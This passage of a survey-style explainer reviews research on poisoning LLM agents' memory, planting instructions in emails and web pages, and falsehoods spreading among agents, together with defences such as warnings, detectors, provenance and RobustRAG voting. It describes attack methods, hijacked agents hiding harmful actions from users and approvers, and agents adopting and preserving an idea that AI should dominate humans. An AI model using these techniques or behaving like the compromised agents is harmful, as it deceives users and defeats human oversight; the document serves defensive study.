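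Agents are less easily misled by false memories about things they already know. Sakib and Das (2026), in *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents*, planted false facts before multiple-choice questions on machine learning, cybersecurity and networking. Only about 8% of answers changed, although 34% did in cybersecurity for the weakest model, Phi3-14B. An agent that knows the capital of Australia can reject a note that gives it as Sydney, but it has no prior knowledge of how a manager wants invoices paid, so it has little basis for rejecting a false note about that.

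### From three stages to a whole attack

The success rate of the whole attack is the product of three rates:

(stored) × (retrieved, if stored) × (followed, if retrieved)

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, with conversation goals and related requests, the separate measurements give

0.642 × 0.91 × 0.69 ≈ 0.40

Pulipaka and colleagues also ran the complete chain without replacing any entries, and there the attack succeeded in 52% of cases:

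0.720 × 0.875 × 0.825 ≈ 0.52

The two results differ partly because the complete run covered only 100 related cases, in which Claude stored the false entry more often than in the full set of 500. The complete run also kept the attack's exact wording, and Claude followed those entries more often than the standardised ones. A model may be more likely to follow the kind of entry it will write. With 100 cases, the 52% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

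Multiplying separate measurements can also overstate the risk. For GPT-5.4 on related agent tasks, the product is 79%, but the complete run gave 63%. For Claude on related agent tasks, both methods give between 3 and 4%, though the complete-run figure is based on only three successful attacks. Across the five models in the complete runs, attacks succeeded in 41 to 74% of related conversations and 3 to 66% of related agent tasks. They succeeded in at most 1% of unrelated conversations and 5% of unrelated agent tasks.

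Those low rates for unrelated requests depend on a memory manager that leaves out irrelevant entries. Many systems instead retrieve the entries whose text is most similar to the request, however weak the match. With 40 to 60 memories stored, a search that returned the closest five included the false action entry in 98 to 99% of unrelated agent tasks. With this kind of search, the estimated success rate of the whole attack rose to 27.5% for one model.

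The researchers also tried some attacks on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25. The researchers chose attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so these results confirm that the experimental set-up resembles the real products but don't show how often a new attack would succeed.

### Warnings, markings and adaptive attacks

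Pulipaka and colleagues tested four defences that change only the text the model receives:

- A simple warning in the standing instructions not to save memories on the strength of outside documents alone.
- An optimised warning, which a program improved over many rounds by studying how earlier versions had failed. Its main rule is to save something only if the user's own typed message asks for it.
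- Markers around the document, with a reminder that its contents are untrusted.
- The simple warning and the markers together.

They then created an adaptive attack by repeating the search for an attack text with the defence in place. Each cell shows how often models with their own memory tool stored false entries with conversation goals, first under the original attack and then under the adaptive one.

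| Defence | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple warning | 96.8%, 93.2% | 94.6%, 90.4% | 21.0%, 6.6% | 0%, 0% | 86.6%, 98.8% | 89.4%, 96.6% |
| Optimised warning | 0%, 2.6% | 1.2%, 15.2% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 6.2%, 64.6% | 0.4%, 25.2% |
| Markers | 69.6%, 84.0% | 4.6%, 4.8% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 4.8%, 3.2% | 78.8%, 67.4% |
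| Simple warning and markers | 16.0%, 26.4% | 1.8%, 2.6% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0.2% | 3.4%, 3.0% | 68.2%, 56.4% |

The optimised warning would have looked like a solution for every model if it had been tested only against the original attack. The adaptive attack raised the rate tenfold for Kimi and from almost nothing to about a quarter for DeepSeek (21.8% in the paper's text, 25.2% in its table). No single defence was best for all six models. Markers protected Kimi better than the optimised warning did but barely helped GPT-5.4, so a company that switches models has to test its defences again.

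The adaptive attack did worse than the original in several cells, so it was not always a stronger test. The zeros for Claude and Gemini show that these defences withstood two particular attack texts, but a longer search might still find one that works.

The warnings did little harm to ordinary use. When users directly asked the assistants to remember something, the assistants saved an entry in 839 of 840 trials, and its content matched the request in 95% of them. But these requests came without a document, so the trials don't show whether the warnings would interfere with a likely request such as a manager asking the purchasing agent to read a contract and remember its delivery terms.

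### Detecting the attack before it reaches memory

Another defence scans each document before the assistant reads it. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, a small open model, Gemma-4-26B, flagged at least 99.9% of documents with planted instructions and raised no false alarms. It also located the planted passage in more than 95% of cases, so software could remove only that passage.

The researchers also trained probes on the internal activations of six open models as they processed clean and poisoned documents. They needed only 125 documents, each in one clean and two poisoned versions. The best probes scored between about 0.95 and 0.99, where the score is the chance that a probe rates a random poisoned document as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing would score 0.5. A probe trained on one model could work on another, with scores of 0.74 to 0.85, but only after the researchers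 mathematically aligned the two models' activations.

In the models the attack worked on, successful attempts drew more of the model's attention to the planted text than failed ones did. One model, however, attended to the text without ever obeying it. The probes need access to a model's internals, which companies that rent a model usually lack. The adaptive attack targeted the warnings and markers, so the results don't show how well the probes would withstand an attacker trying to evade them.

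Other results suggest that such detectors mainly recognise commands. The document scanner's test used 20 templates of planted instructions. Dash and colleagues tested four existing detectors on a wider range of memory attacks. The best, PromptArmor, caught 84% of attacks with obvious signs, such as a command, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary content. Adapting it to memory attacks didn't help. When Torres and colleagues used ChatGPT as the detector, it flagged 85% of poisoned emails written as orders but only 6% of those that politely stated a false fact. The supplier's remark about the manager's preference would probably go undetected.

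### Checking what goes in and what comes out

If a memory entry looks harmless on its own, a defence has to check where it came from and what it would lead the agent to do. Torres and colleagues built a system that does this before the agent saves a memory and again after it retrieves one. They tested it on an office assistant that reads emails and calendar invitations, using five memory designs and four models. Without a defence, false entries got into memory about 98% of the time, and the agents acted on them about 60% of the time.

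They tried three levels of write approval. The loosest only asks a language model whether the entry will be useful. The middle one asks for four scores between 0 and 1: how useful the entry is (*u*), how reliable (*r*), how identifiable and trusted its origin is (*o*), and how far its type could steer the agent (*t*). A program then calculates

usefulness = 0.6*u* + 0.4*r*

vulnerability = *t* × (1 − *o*)

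and admits the entry if usefulness is above 0.4 and vulnerability below 0.6.

This level stops so little because false entries can have low vulnerability scores. Suppose a stranger writes that a colleague's email address has changed. Contact details have a *t* of 0.1 and an untrusted email has an *o* of 0.2, so the vulnerability is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and the entry passes easily. Even an instruction from a client (*t* = 1, *o* = 0.5) scores only 0.5 and passes if it seems useful. In the tests, the middle level admitted about 70% or more of the false entries with ChatGPT and Gemini.

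The strictest level uses a list of seven questions. It rejects an entry if a language model judges that the entry could redirect messages, leak information or enable unauthorised actions. Otherwise it combines scores for factors such as source, sensitivity and contradiction with other memories, and a second model checks whether the entry has manipulated the first. With three of the four models as judges, this level admitted 15% of false entries on average. With the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, it admitted 77%, apparently because that model couldn't process the long list reliably.

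When the agent retrieves memories, a screen removes any that are irrelevant to the request, contradict trusted information, or contain instructions or unverifiable claims from untrusted sources. Strict approval and the screen together reduced the attack success rate to below 12% on average for the three stronger models and to 20% for Llama.

Contradiction checks have a much larger effect at retrieval than at approval. In strict approval, contradiction is one of four minor questions and can lower the total score by at most 0.1, so it can hardly decide the outcome alone. At retrieval, a conflict with trusted information is enough to remove the entry. This rule could also block genuine changes, such as a new deadline that contradicts the old one, so the researchers included changed deadlines and contact details when they measured its side effects.

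The defences reduced the agents' performance only slightly. The agents learned from a simulated working week, then answered questions and carried out tasks based on it. With the strictest approval or the screen, the similarity of their answers to reference answers fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they chose the right tool about as often as before. These results are for one of the five memory designs, and the researchers report a similar pattern for the others. However, the system needs extra calls to a language model, and a week of invented office work contains fewer odd but legitimate requests than a year of real work.

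The main weakness of the evidence is that Torres and colleagues did not test against adaptive attackers. The optimised warning in *Hidden in Memory* also looked nearly perfect until the researchers designed attacks against it. An attacker who knows the seven questions can write a false entry that scores well on them, for instance by presenting a change of bank details as a routine fact from a known contact.

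### Provenance, quarantine and expiry

Dash and colleagues recommend recording the provenance of every memory entry, so that the agent can give less weight to entries from untrusted sources or quarantine them until someone has checked them. They have not measured how well this works. Torres and colleagues' system labels its entries by source, type and risk, but they didn't test the labels separately from the rest of the screen.

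The source label would have to stay attached when the purchasing agent rewrites or merges notes. The note "Supplier's email, 12 March: says the manager wants its invoices paid without a second check" is harmless and possibly useful, but it becomes dangerous if the agent shortens it to "The manager wants this supplier's invoices paid without a second check", which repeats the claim without its source.

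Asking the manager to approve each memory entry would use knowledge the agent lacks, but only if the manager sees the exact entry and its source. The conditional commands that worked so well on Hermes exploit a vague "yes" that the user meant for something else. People also tend to stop reading approval requests when there are too many, so it would make sense to reserve them for entries about payments, contact details, permissions and where to send files.

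Discarding less important memories offers little protection on its own. Wang and colleagues planted a false entry in an agent that does this, then held 40 rounds of ordinary conversation with it. The attack still succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 95% after ten rounds, while the agent's accuracy on normal questions fell from 94% to 86%. The false entry survived because it seemed important. Deleting every entry after a fixed period, however important it seems, would limit the number of later sessions that one false entry could affect. However, the agent would also forget correct preferences and have to ask for them again.

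Wang and colleagues found a similar trade-off with another filter, which discards entries with wording to which a language model assigns a low probability. Tightening it from the loosest to the strictest setting cut their attack's success rate from 88% to 40%, but also cut accuracy on normal questions from 86% to 71%. Paraphrasing both the entries and the users' questions stopped AgentPoison completely, but MemPoison still succeeded 77 to 89% of the time.

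### Cases outside the laboratory

Companies have already tried to plant memories in other people's assistants. In February, Microsoft (2026) described websites whose "Summarize with AI" buttons contain hidden instructions. Clicking the button opens an assistant with a prewritten prompt, which asks for a summary but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, and noted that free tools make them easy to create.

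These prompts arrive through a link the user clicks, so the assistant may treat them as the user's own request. In that case, a rule to save only what the user asks for would not stop them. Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many assistants stored the instruction or changed their recommendations. The companies aimed to advertise rather than steal, though a biased recommendation on medical or financial matters could still do serious harm.

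Security researchers have found more dangerous vulnerabilities. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, by Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, covers planted instructions that persist in an agent's memory. Dash and colleagues cite it as a demonstration on Amazon's Bedrock service. Cisco found a way to alter the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so that it gave developers insecure advice in every project and session, even after they restarted the computer. Anthropic removed the underlying capability from the agent's system prompt in version 2.1.50.

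OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* explains that the attack started from a routine developer workflow. It was written by a co-lead of OWASP's memory poisoning entry who also took part in the Cisco research. Cisco's Idan Habler argues in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) that companies should manage agents' memories as carefully as passwords and user identities. He also warns that one poisoned memory can reach other users and agents.

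These cases are consistent with the view that attackers do not yet use memory poisoning widely. The Claude Code and Bedrock cases were researchers' demonstrations, and the only campaign by outsiders was promotional. None of the reports documents a theft or fraudulent payment caused by a planted memory. Still, the absence of known victims is weaker evidence here than for most attacks, because a company that paid an inflated invoice in June might never connect the loss with the email that planted the false memory in March.

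## How a deceived agent passes the falsehood on

Suppose the company splits the chair purchase among three agents. A research agent looks for suppliers, a compliance agent checks them against the company's rules, and the purchasing agent places the order. The supplier then has to fool only the research agent with its fake fire-test report. The other two get the test result from another agent, and the manager reads about it in the purchasing agent's report.

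### Why repetition makes a claim look stronger

A false claim can gain credibility at each step, even if every agent after the first does its job honestly:

1. The research agent reads the supplier's page and tells the other agents that the chair passed its fire test.
2. Its message, or a later summary of the message, leaves out that the claim came from the supplier.
3. The research agent files a note in the shared document store, where the claim now looks like an internal record.
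4. The compliance agent finds the note, sees that it agrees with the message, and records that the chair meets the rules.
5. The purchasing agent searches for the chair and finds a web page, a note and a compliance record that all agree.

The purchasing agent seems to have three witnesses, but all three depend on one page. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much this matters. If *n* independent sources report a pass, then

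odds after = odds before × *L*ⁿ

where *L* is how many times likelier a source is to report a pass when the chair passed than when it failed. Suppose the agent starts undecided, at odds of 1 to 1, and *L* is 3. Three independent reports raise the odds to 27 to 1, a probability of 96%. If two of the reports only repeat the first, *n* is 1 and the probability is 75%. A supplier that would publish the same report whether or not its chair passed has an *L* of 1, so its page should leave the agent undecided however many other agents repeat it.

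Agents that each read the page for themselves aren't independent either, because they share the source. If they also run on the same model, they are likely to miss the same things. Seymour and Claudius, the two agents at the Wall Street Journal's shop, had both problems when they discussed the forged board minutes.

### The Mandela effect in a group of agents

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, measured how far a planted claim spreads through a group. They compare the outcome to the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory. In each group of six agents, one, the fabricator, was told to promote a false claim, and the other five had to judge it honestly. Each of the 540 claims placed an invented thing in a category.

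The fabricator sent out a message and published an article on a simulated web, which otherwise held only background pages. In each of the ten rounds that followed, an honest agent searched the web for the claim and received three results. It combined these with its neighbours' messages and its own memory, then accepted the claim, rejected it or declared itself uncertain. It explained its decision to its neighbours and updated its memory. If it had accepted the claim, it also published an article in support, which other agents could find in the next round.

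| Model | Accepted when asked alone | Accepted after ten rounds | Claims that all five agents accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 39.9% | 37.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50.4% | 43.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1% | 67.5% | 55.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.0% | 68.7% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% | 85.0% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88.1% | 85.6% |
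| Qwen3-14B | 0.2% | 90.0% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 91.2% | 89.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 94.5% | 92.5% |

The last two columns show averages over three layouts of which agents could message which. For most models, the layout had little effect on how many agents accepted a claim, but it did affect how quickly they settled.

The last column shows that agreement among the agents is weak evidence for a claim. If five Claude Sonnet 5 agents had each accepted claims independently 35.1% of the time, they would have unanimously accepted about 0.5% of the claims (0.351⁵). They unanimously accepted 31.8%. Some of the difference arises because certain claims are easier to believe than others, but once one agent had accepted a claim, a second agent's acceptance still added little information.

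The difference between the first and second columns overstates the group's effect. An agent asked alone had no article to read, so the difference includes the effect of false evidence on a single agent. The background pages never mentioned the invented things, so at the start nothing on the web contradicted the claim, and the fabricator added a new article every round. Acceptance also stayed high when honest agents published nothing. Deceived agents can spread a falsehood by republishing it, but in this experiment the fabricator could succeed without that.

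Implausible claims don't spread much less than plausible ones. Across the four Qwen models, acceptance fell from 97.8% for highly plausible claims to 82.4% for impossible ones. Commercial claims were accepted most often, at 98.1%, compared with 72.4% for mathematical ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that invented products don't stand out because new products appear all the time. If so, purchasing agents are particularly at risk.

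To test persistence, the researchers removed the fabricator after five rounds but left its articles and the other agents' memories in place. Five rounds later, acceptance had changed by at most 0.8 percentage points at any level of plausibility. They ran this test on only two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Corrections reduced acceptance of the false claim more than precautions did. Without a defence, the acceptance rate was 84.4%. A reminder to think independently and weigh the evidence reduced it to 79.7%, and labelling the original web pages as official reduced it only to 83.4%. After the fabricator had left, articles refuting the claim reduced acceptance to 57.1%, and a correction sent to every agent reduced it to 27.8%. But somebody has to know which claim is false before they can send such a correction.

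### Ideas that ask to be copied

A planted text can also contain instructions for each agent to pass it on. *Prompt Infection* (2024) described injected commands that copy themselves from agent to agent, and found that they were more effective than commands that don't copy themselves in most scenarios. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that spread by persuasion instead, with agents convincing one another to adopt an idea and pass it on. Most of their "mind viruses" are goals or values rather than false claims, but some depend on a falsehood. One got agents to delete a user's files by presenting the files as rubbish left by a previous user.

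In the first experiment, six agents shared a programming project. The researchers put the idea into one agent's standing instructions and allowed that agent only to message the others. They had found effective wordings by having a language model rewrite the text over many generations and keeping the versions that spread best. They counted another agent as infected only if it clearly argued for the idea in the notes it left in its memory file.

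A devotion to whales spread through groups of agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, and they left their programming tasks to plan software for translating whale calls. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Gemini agents that adopted the idea often wrote files to preserve it, but they probed the surrounding network in only 1 of 20 trials. The ideas spread much less when the first agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to convince the rest.

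The second experiment tested longer chains. An infected agent met a fresh one, they exchanged messages, and the harness then wiped both contexts, so the idea survived only if the new agent had written it to a file. If each meeting passes on the idea with probability *p* and each infected agent meets *k* others, the idea keeps growing when

*p* × *k* > 1

Some ideas spread through ten meetings in a row while their content changed. For instance, a message about American dominance turned into one about the type of processor the agents ran on. Texts with instructions to copy them word for word changed less.

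The text's spread depended heavily on where the new agent stored it. About 88% of infected agents wrote it into a file that the harness loads into their standing instructions, and these agents infected the next one 55% of the time. At that rate, two meetings per agent would be enough for the number of infected agents to grow. Agents that stored the text in another file infected the next one only 17% of the time, mostly because they never mentioned it.

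Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions gave almost complete protection, even against texts that the researchers had evolved to overcome the warning. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to delete the idea. The reminder in the Mandela-effect study had only a weak effect. This is probably because agents can recognise a mind virus by its request to be copied, while a false claim about a chair has no such feature to give it away.

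The experiments begin with one agent that already has the idea in its instructions, and an outsider would first have to put it there. Outside the laboratory there is little sign of such spread, and large outbreaks among agents remain a prediction. Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but none was very successful. Their usual method also failed on a local imitation of the site, where agents were more suspicious and other posts diluted the message.

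### Three kinds of false output

The falsehood causes harm when a person acts on it. A deceived agent can mislead the manager in three ways, and the manager would have to check a different place to discover each one.

| Output | What the manager reads | Where the truth is |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere false report | "The chairs are certified," which the agent believes | Outside the agent's sources, for example in the laboratory's register |
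| Summary written to an attacker's order | A wrong amount or deadline, which hidden text told the agent to give | In the original email |
| Report that hides an action | "I processed the invoice," with no mention of the data the agent also sent out | In the log of the agent's actions |

Who counts as the deceiver in the last case depends on why the agent left the action out.

Deceived AI assistants have already passed falsehoods on to the public. Yu and colleagues describe a 2026 investigation in which paid services filled the web with promotional articles for a smart wristband that did not exist. Several AI assistants then recommended it as a top choice. The assistants were not trying to deceive users, and a user who asked for the source of the recommendation could have received a list of real web pages.

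### Summaries written to order

An attacker who controls a summary doesn't need the agent to take any harmful action, because the person who reads the summary takes it. Gibney tested this at the security company Forcepoint in August 2026 (*An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*). He built a simple tool that sent emails to Claude Haiku 4.5 for summarising, and prepared two versions of an email about an invoice. They looked almost identical to a person, but 472 of the 1,009 characters in the second version were invisible. The invisible text contained false details and an instruction to the model not to mention that text.

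All ten summaries of the altered email gave the false amount of €46,200, more than five times the real one, and a false date. None contained the real deadline or any hint of a contradiction. All ten summaries of the clean email were correct on these points.

The ten successes are weaker evidence than they seem. Gibney used one email and one model, and set the model to vary its wording as little as possible, so the runs were close to repeats of a single trial. The tool also had none of the usual protections. One of his recommendations is to give the model only the text a reader can see. That would have stopped this attack, but not one that puts the falsehood in visible text.

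Finished products have shown the same weakness, but less consistently. *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* (Underhill, 2026) reports that researchers at Permiso put instructions in emails that made Microsoft's Copilot include fake security alerts in its summaries. According to *Copilotにフィッシング攻撃のリスクが判明、AIがだまされる時代に* (Mynavi News, 2026), Copilot sometimes ignored or refused the instructions, and the Teams version was the most susceptible of the three Permiso tested.

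Criminals have started trying to deceive people through their AI assistants. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* describes real phishing emails that the security company Barracuda analysed in October 2026. The emails contained hidden text that could make an assistant present them as legitimate or urgent. In another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice email contained instructions for the assistant to add a false priority task to change a supplier's payment details. Barracuda did not say how common the emails were, and the article names no victims.

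### Reports that hide what the agent did

Most tests of prompt injection measure only whether the agent carried out the attacker's command. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition run by Gray Swan that also assessed whether the user could have noticed. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

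Each scenario gave the agent an ordinary task and let the attacker fill in part of one email, file or web page. In one, the agent had to look for urgent emails, and the attacker tried to make it mark a message about a critical deadline as read and omit it from its summary. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model then scored the agent's final reply. For the attack to succeed, the reply had to show no sign of the injection or the action, and in some scenarios it also had to give a false explanation.

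In 34 of the competition's 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent hid it from the user. The other 7 checked only the agent's action, although *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) says that every attack had to be hidden to count.

| Model | Successful attempts | Share of harmful actions that also passed the check on the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 23.7% |
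| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 41.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | about 53% |

The success rate is roughly the product of two rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and produced a clean reply in about 53% of those cases, which gives

0.16 × 0.53 ≈ 0.085

Attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 4.8% of the time, and the rates for the other models also fell between those for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini. Even Claude Opus 4.5 hid about one in four of the harmful actions it took. A company that counts only the hijackings its staff notice would miss a sizeable share of them.

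Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because the attackers could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, and the organisers had asked for extra filters to be switched off. However, a real attacker may be able to send a second email after seeing what the first one did. Successes also continued at a steady rate throughout the competition, so persistent attackers could succeed against even the strongest model.

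All these models are now old, and Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that developers are getting much better at blocking injections in specific cases, but the success rates it cites don't show how many of the successful attacks also left the user with a report that showed nothing wrong.

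### Approval on the agent's word

Many companies require a person to approve an agent's important actions. If the approver sees only the agent's description, an attacker who controls the agent also controls what the approver reads. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to email a report to the user's boss. The compromised agent adds a blind copy to the attacker and describes everything about the email except the blind copy.

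Fifteen language models acting as approvers reviewed this request. All 15 approved it when they read the agent's description, but refused it when trusted software, which the agent couldn't influence, listed the actual recipients. Across all the attacks in this test, the models caught 30% when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the software's version. The software's version also led them to refuse 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so the result shows how much information the agent's description can leave out, not how often a manager would notice.

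People rarely seem to notice when an agent they are working with has been deceived. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 participants work with a compromised agent on realistic tasks. In one, participants had to choose the best job candidate with help from an agent influenced by a hidden note in a CV. Only 8.6% of participants sensed that something was wrong, and 2.7%, about eight people, correctly identified the attack, although three quarters had said they were confident of spotting risks from AI. Technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios, apparently because they judged how the agent worked rather than what it produced.

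The participants were trying to finish a task rather than look for attacks, so an approver with a specific question might do better. But Li and colleagues found that warnings alone often increased trust in the agent, because people took them as a sign of openness. The effective warnings interrupted the work and made checking easy.

Showing people more of the agent's work doesn't necessarily help either. In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people who read a detailed list of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

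People who approve an agent's actions also get tired. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31, the approval request did not make clear what would happen to the files. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that people are more likely to agree with a system if it shows its decision before they have formed their own.

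Attackers could exploit this fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats a prediction from *AI Agent Traps* that some attacks will aim to wear approvers out or feed them harmless-looking summaries. The competition showed that injected text can produce such summaries, but nobody has yet demonstrated an attack that exhausts real approvers. The closest test is a simulation by Kodathala and colleagues, in which a flood of requests got past a modelled human approver 45 to 60% of the time, even with the trusted display.

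An accurate display of the action also doesn't help when the falsehood lies in the reason for it. If the purchasing agent believes the forged certificate, trusted software would correctly show the manager a payment of €45,000 to the right supplier for 300 chairs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself, and proposes showing the approver its provenance. For the chairs, the manager would need to see that the only evidence of a fire test came from the company selling them.

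## Checking a claim before acting on it

OpenAI observed in March 2026 that detecting a well-made attack amounts to detecting a lie. If so, the purchasing agent gains little by reading a forged fire-safety certificate more closely. It needs information from outside the document, such as who issued the certificate, whether anyone else can confirm it, and how the file reached the agent.

### Corroboration and source weighting

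The most direct check is to look up the certificate in the laboratory's register, because the supplier can't write to it. Another web page that mentions the certificate is worth much less if the supplier could have written that page too. To get independent corroboration, the agent would have to:

1. Turn the claim into something checkable, such as "certificate 4471 covers this model of chair".
2. Find a source that the supplier doesn't control.
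3. Reach it without using the supplier's own links or phone numbers, which could lead to a fake register.
4. Find out where that source got its information, in case it only repeats the supplier.

Models don't reliably check claims on their own. One false passage among ten was often enough to mislead the older models that Zhan and colleagues tested, so those models weren't applying even a simple majority check. Agents may also blend conflicting sources into one confident answer, a failure that *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) scores separately.

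Source weighting gives some sources more influence than others. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested whether 13 open models do this without being told to. It gave each model two tables, each attributed to an invented source, that disagreed about an invented person, company or product. Most models favoured tables attributed to government agencies and newspapers over those attributed to private individuals and social media users.

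Repetition overrode this preference. When the same social media user's table appeared twice, the models' answers shifted towards it by about 30 percentage points on average, enough to make all of them prefer it to the government's table. Identical tables from two different users had a similar effect (34 points). But the shift was only 6 points when a single table named both users as its sources, so the models were responding to repeated text rather than to the number of sources.

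Telling the models to consider the sources' credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Schuster and colleagues then trained a small model to give the same answer whether or not a claim was repeated. This training, combined with an instruction to consider the sources, reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% and kept at least 72.5% of the original source preferences. The models had to answer immediately, so an agent that reasons first might do better.

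The source names in this experiment were text in the prompt, and a supplier can type a ministry's name at the top of its own page. It is safer for software to assign the weights based on where it fetched each page. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) describes RAGRank, a system that adds the source's authority to each page's search score, so that pages from obscure sites are less likely to reach the model.

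### Provenance and signed results

A provenance record shows whether several confirmations share one origin. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), the record should link each tool call to the source of its inputs, its output, and the later steps that used that output. In the chair example, the manager could trace the payment back to the compliance record, then to the research agent's note, and finally to the supplier's web page. Source labels on stored memories serve the same purpose.

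Digital signatures make such records hard to fake. Software calculates a short fingerprint of the tool's output and signs it with a secret key. Altering even one character of the output changes its fingerprint, so anyone with the matching public key can check that the output is unchanged.

*Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes a system that issues a signed receipt for every tool call. The receipt records the tool's name, its inputs, the fingerprint of the output, the time, and whether the call ran and succeeded. The system provides no way to sign the model's own prose or untrusted text from a tool. The purchasing agent therefore couldn't produce a valid receipt for a register search that never happened.

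A signature proves where a claim came from but does not prove that the claim is true. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signing the outputs of AI services, states this limit explicitly. The value of a signature depends on who signed what. The laboratory's signature on the fire-safety certificate tells the manager that the laboratory issued it, while a search service's signature on its results tells the manager only that the service returned the supplier's page.

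Signatures also don't show why an agent did something. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when an agent makes a tool call because of an injected command, the call still gets a valid signature. Signing takes only about a thousandth of the time a model needs to respond. But *Beyond Training* (2026) found that only two of the four AI vendors it examined offered some form of signing, and neither form let outsiders verify where a result came from.

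### Answering from each passage separately

Often there is no register to consult, and the agent has to rely on search results that may include planted pages. RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, keeps a planted passage from influencing how the model reads the others:

1. The system retrieves a number of passages, usually ten, and separates them.
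2. The model answers the question from each passage alone, or replies that it doesn't know.
3. A program extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. Repeating a keyword within one answer adds nothing.
4. The program discards rare keywords, and the model writes a final answer from the rest without seeing the passages again.

Another version of RobustRAG combines the answers token by token. For each possible next token, it adds up the probabilities that the model assigns when it reads each passage alone. No probability can exceed 1, so a single passage has limited influence on the total. For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a vote.

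Suppose the purchasing agent asks whether a chair passed its fire test, when in fact it failed. Of the ten passages the agent retrieves, five say that the chair failed, two don't mention the test, and three, planted by the supplier, say that it passed. Answering from each passage separately gives five answers of "failed", three of "passed" and two of "I don't know", so "failed" wins the vote. Whatever the planted passages contain, even injected commands, they produce only three votes. But if the supplier gets six passages into the top ten, at most four can be truthful, and "passed" wins.

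A robustness certificate states how much planting an answer is sure to withstand. For a vote, let *a* be the number of honest passages that support the leading answer, *b* the number that support the runner-up, and *m* the number of planted passages. The attacker can't change the outcome if

*a* − *b* > *m*

With three planted passages, this gives 5 − 0 > 3, so the answer is safe. With six, the left side is at most 4, so safety isn't guaranteed. Silent passages don't help. If the supplier plants a fourth passage that pushes out one of the five truthful ones, the vote is tied at four each, even though the supplier controls only four of the ten passages.

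When a test question is certified, the quality of RobustRAG's answer can't fall below a calculated minimum, whatever the attacker writes in the permitted number of passages and however well they know the defence. Using two small open models, Xiang and colleagues could certify correct answers to 69 to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26 to 38% of short-answer questions with one planted passage in ten. When half the passages were planted, they could certify none.

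The other questions had no guarantee, but the system could still answer them correctly under attack. In tests with two known kinds of attack, the attacker got the desired answer at most 15% of the time, compared with over 90% in some tests without the defence.

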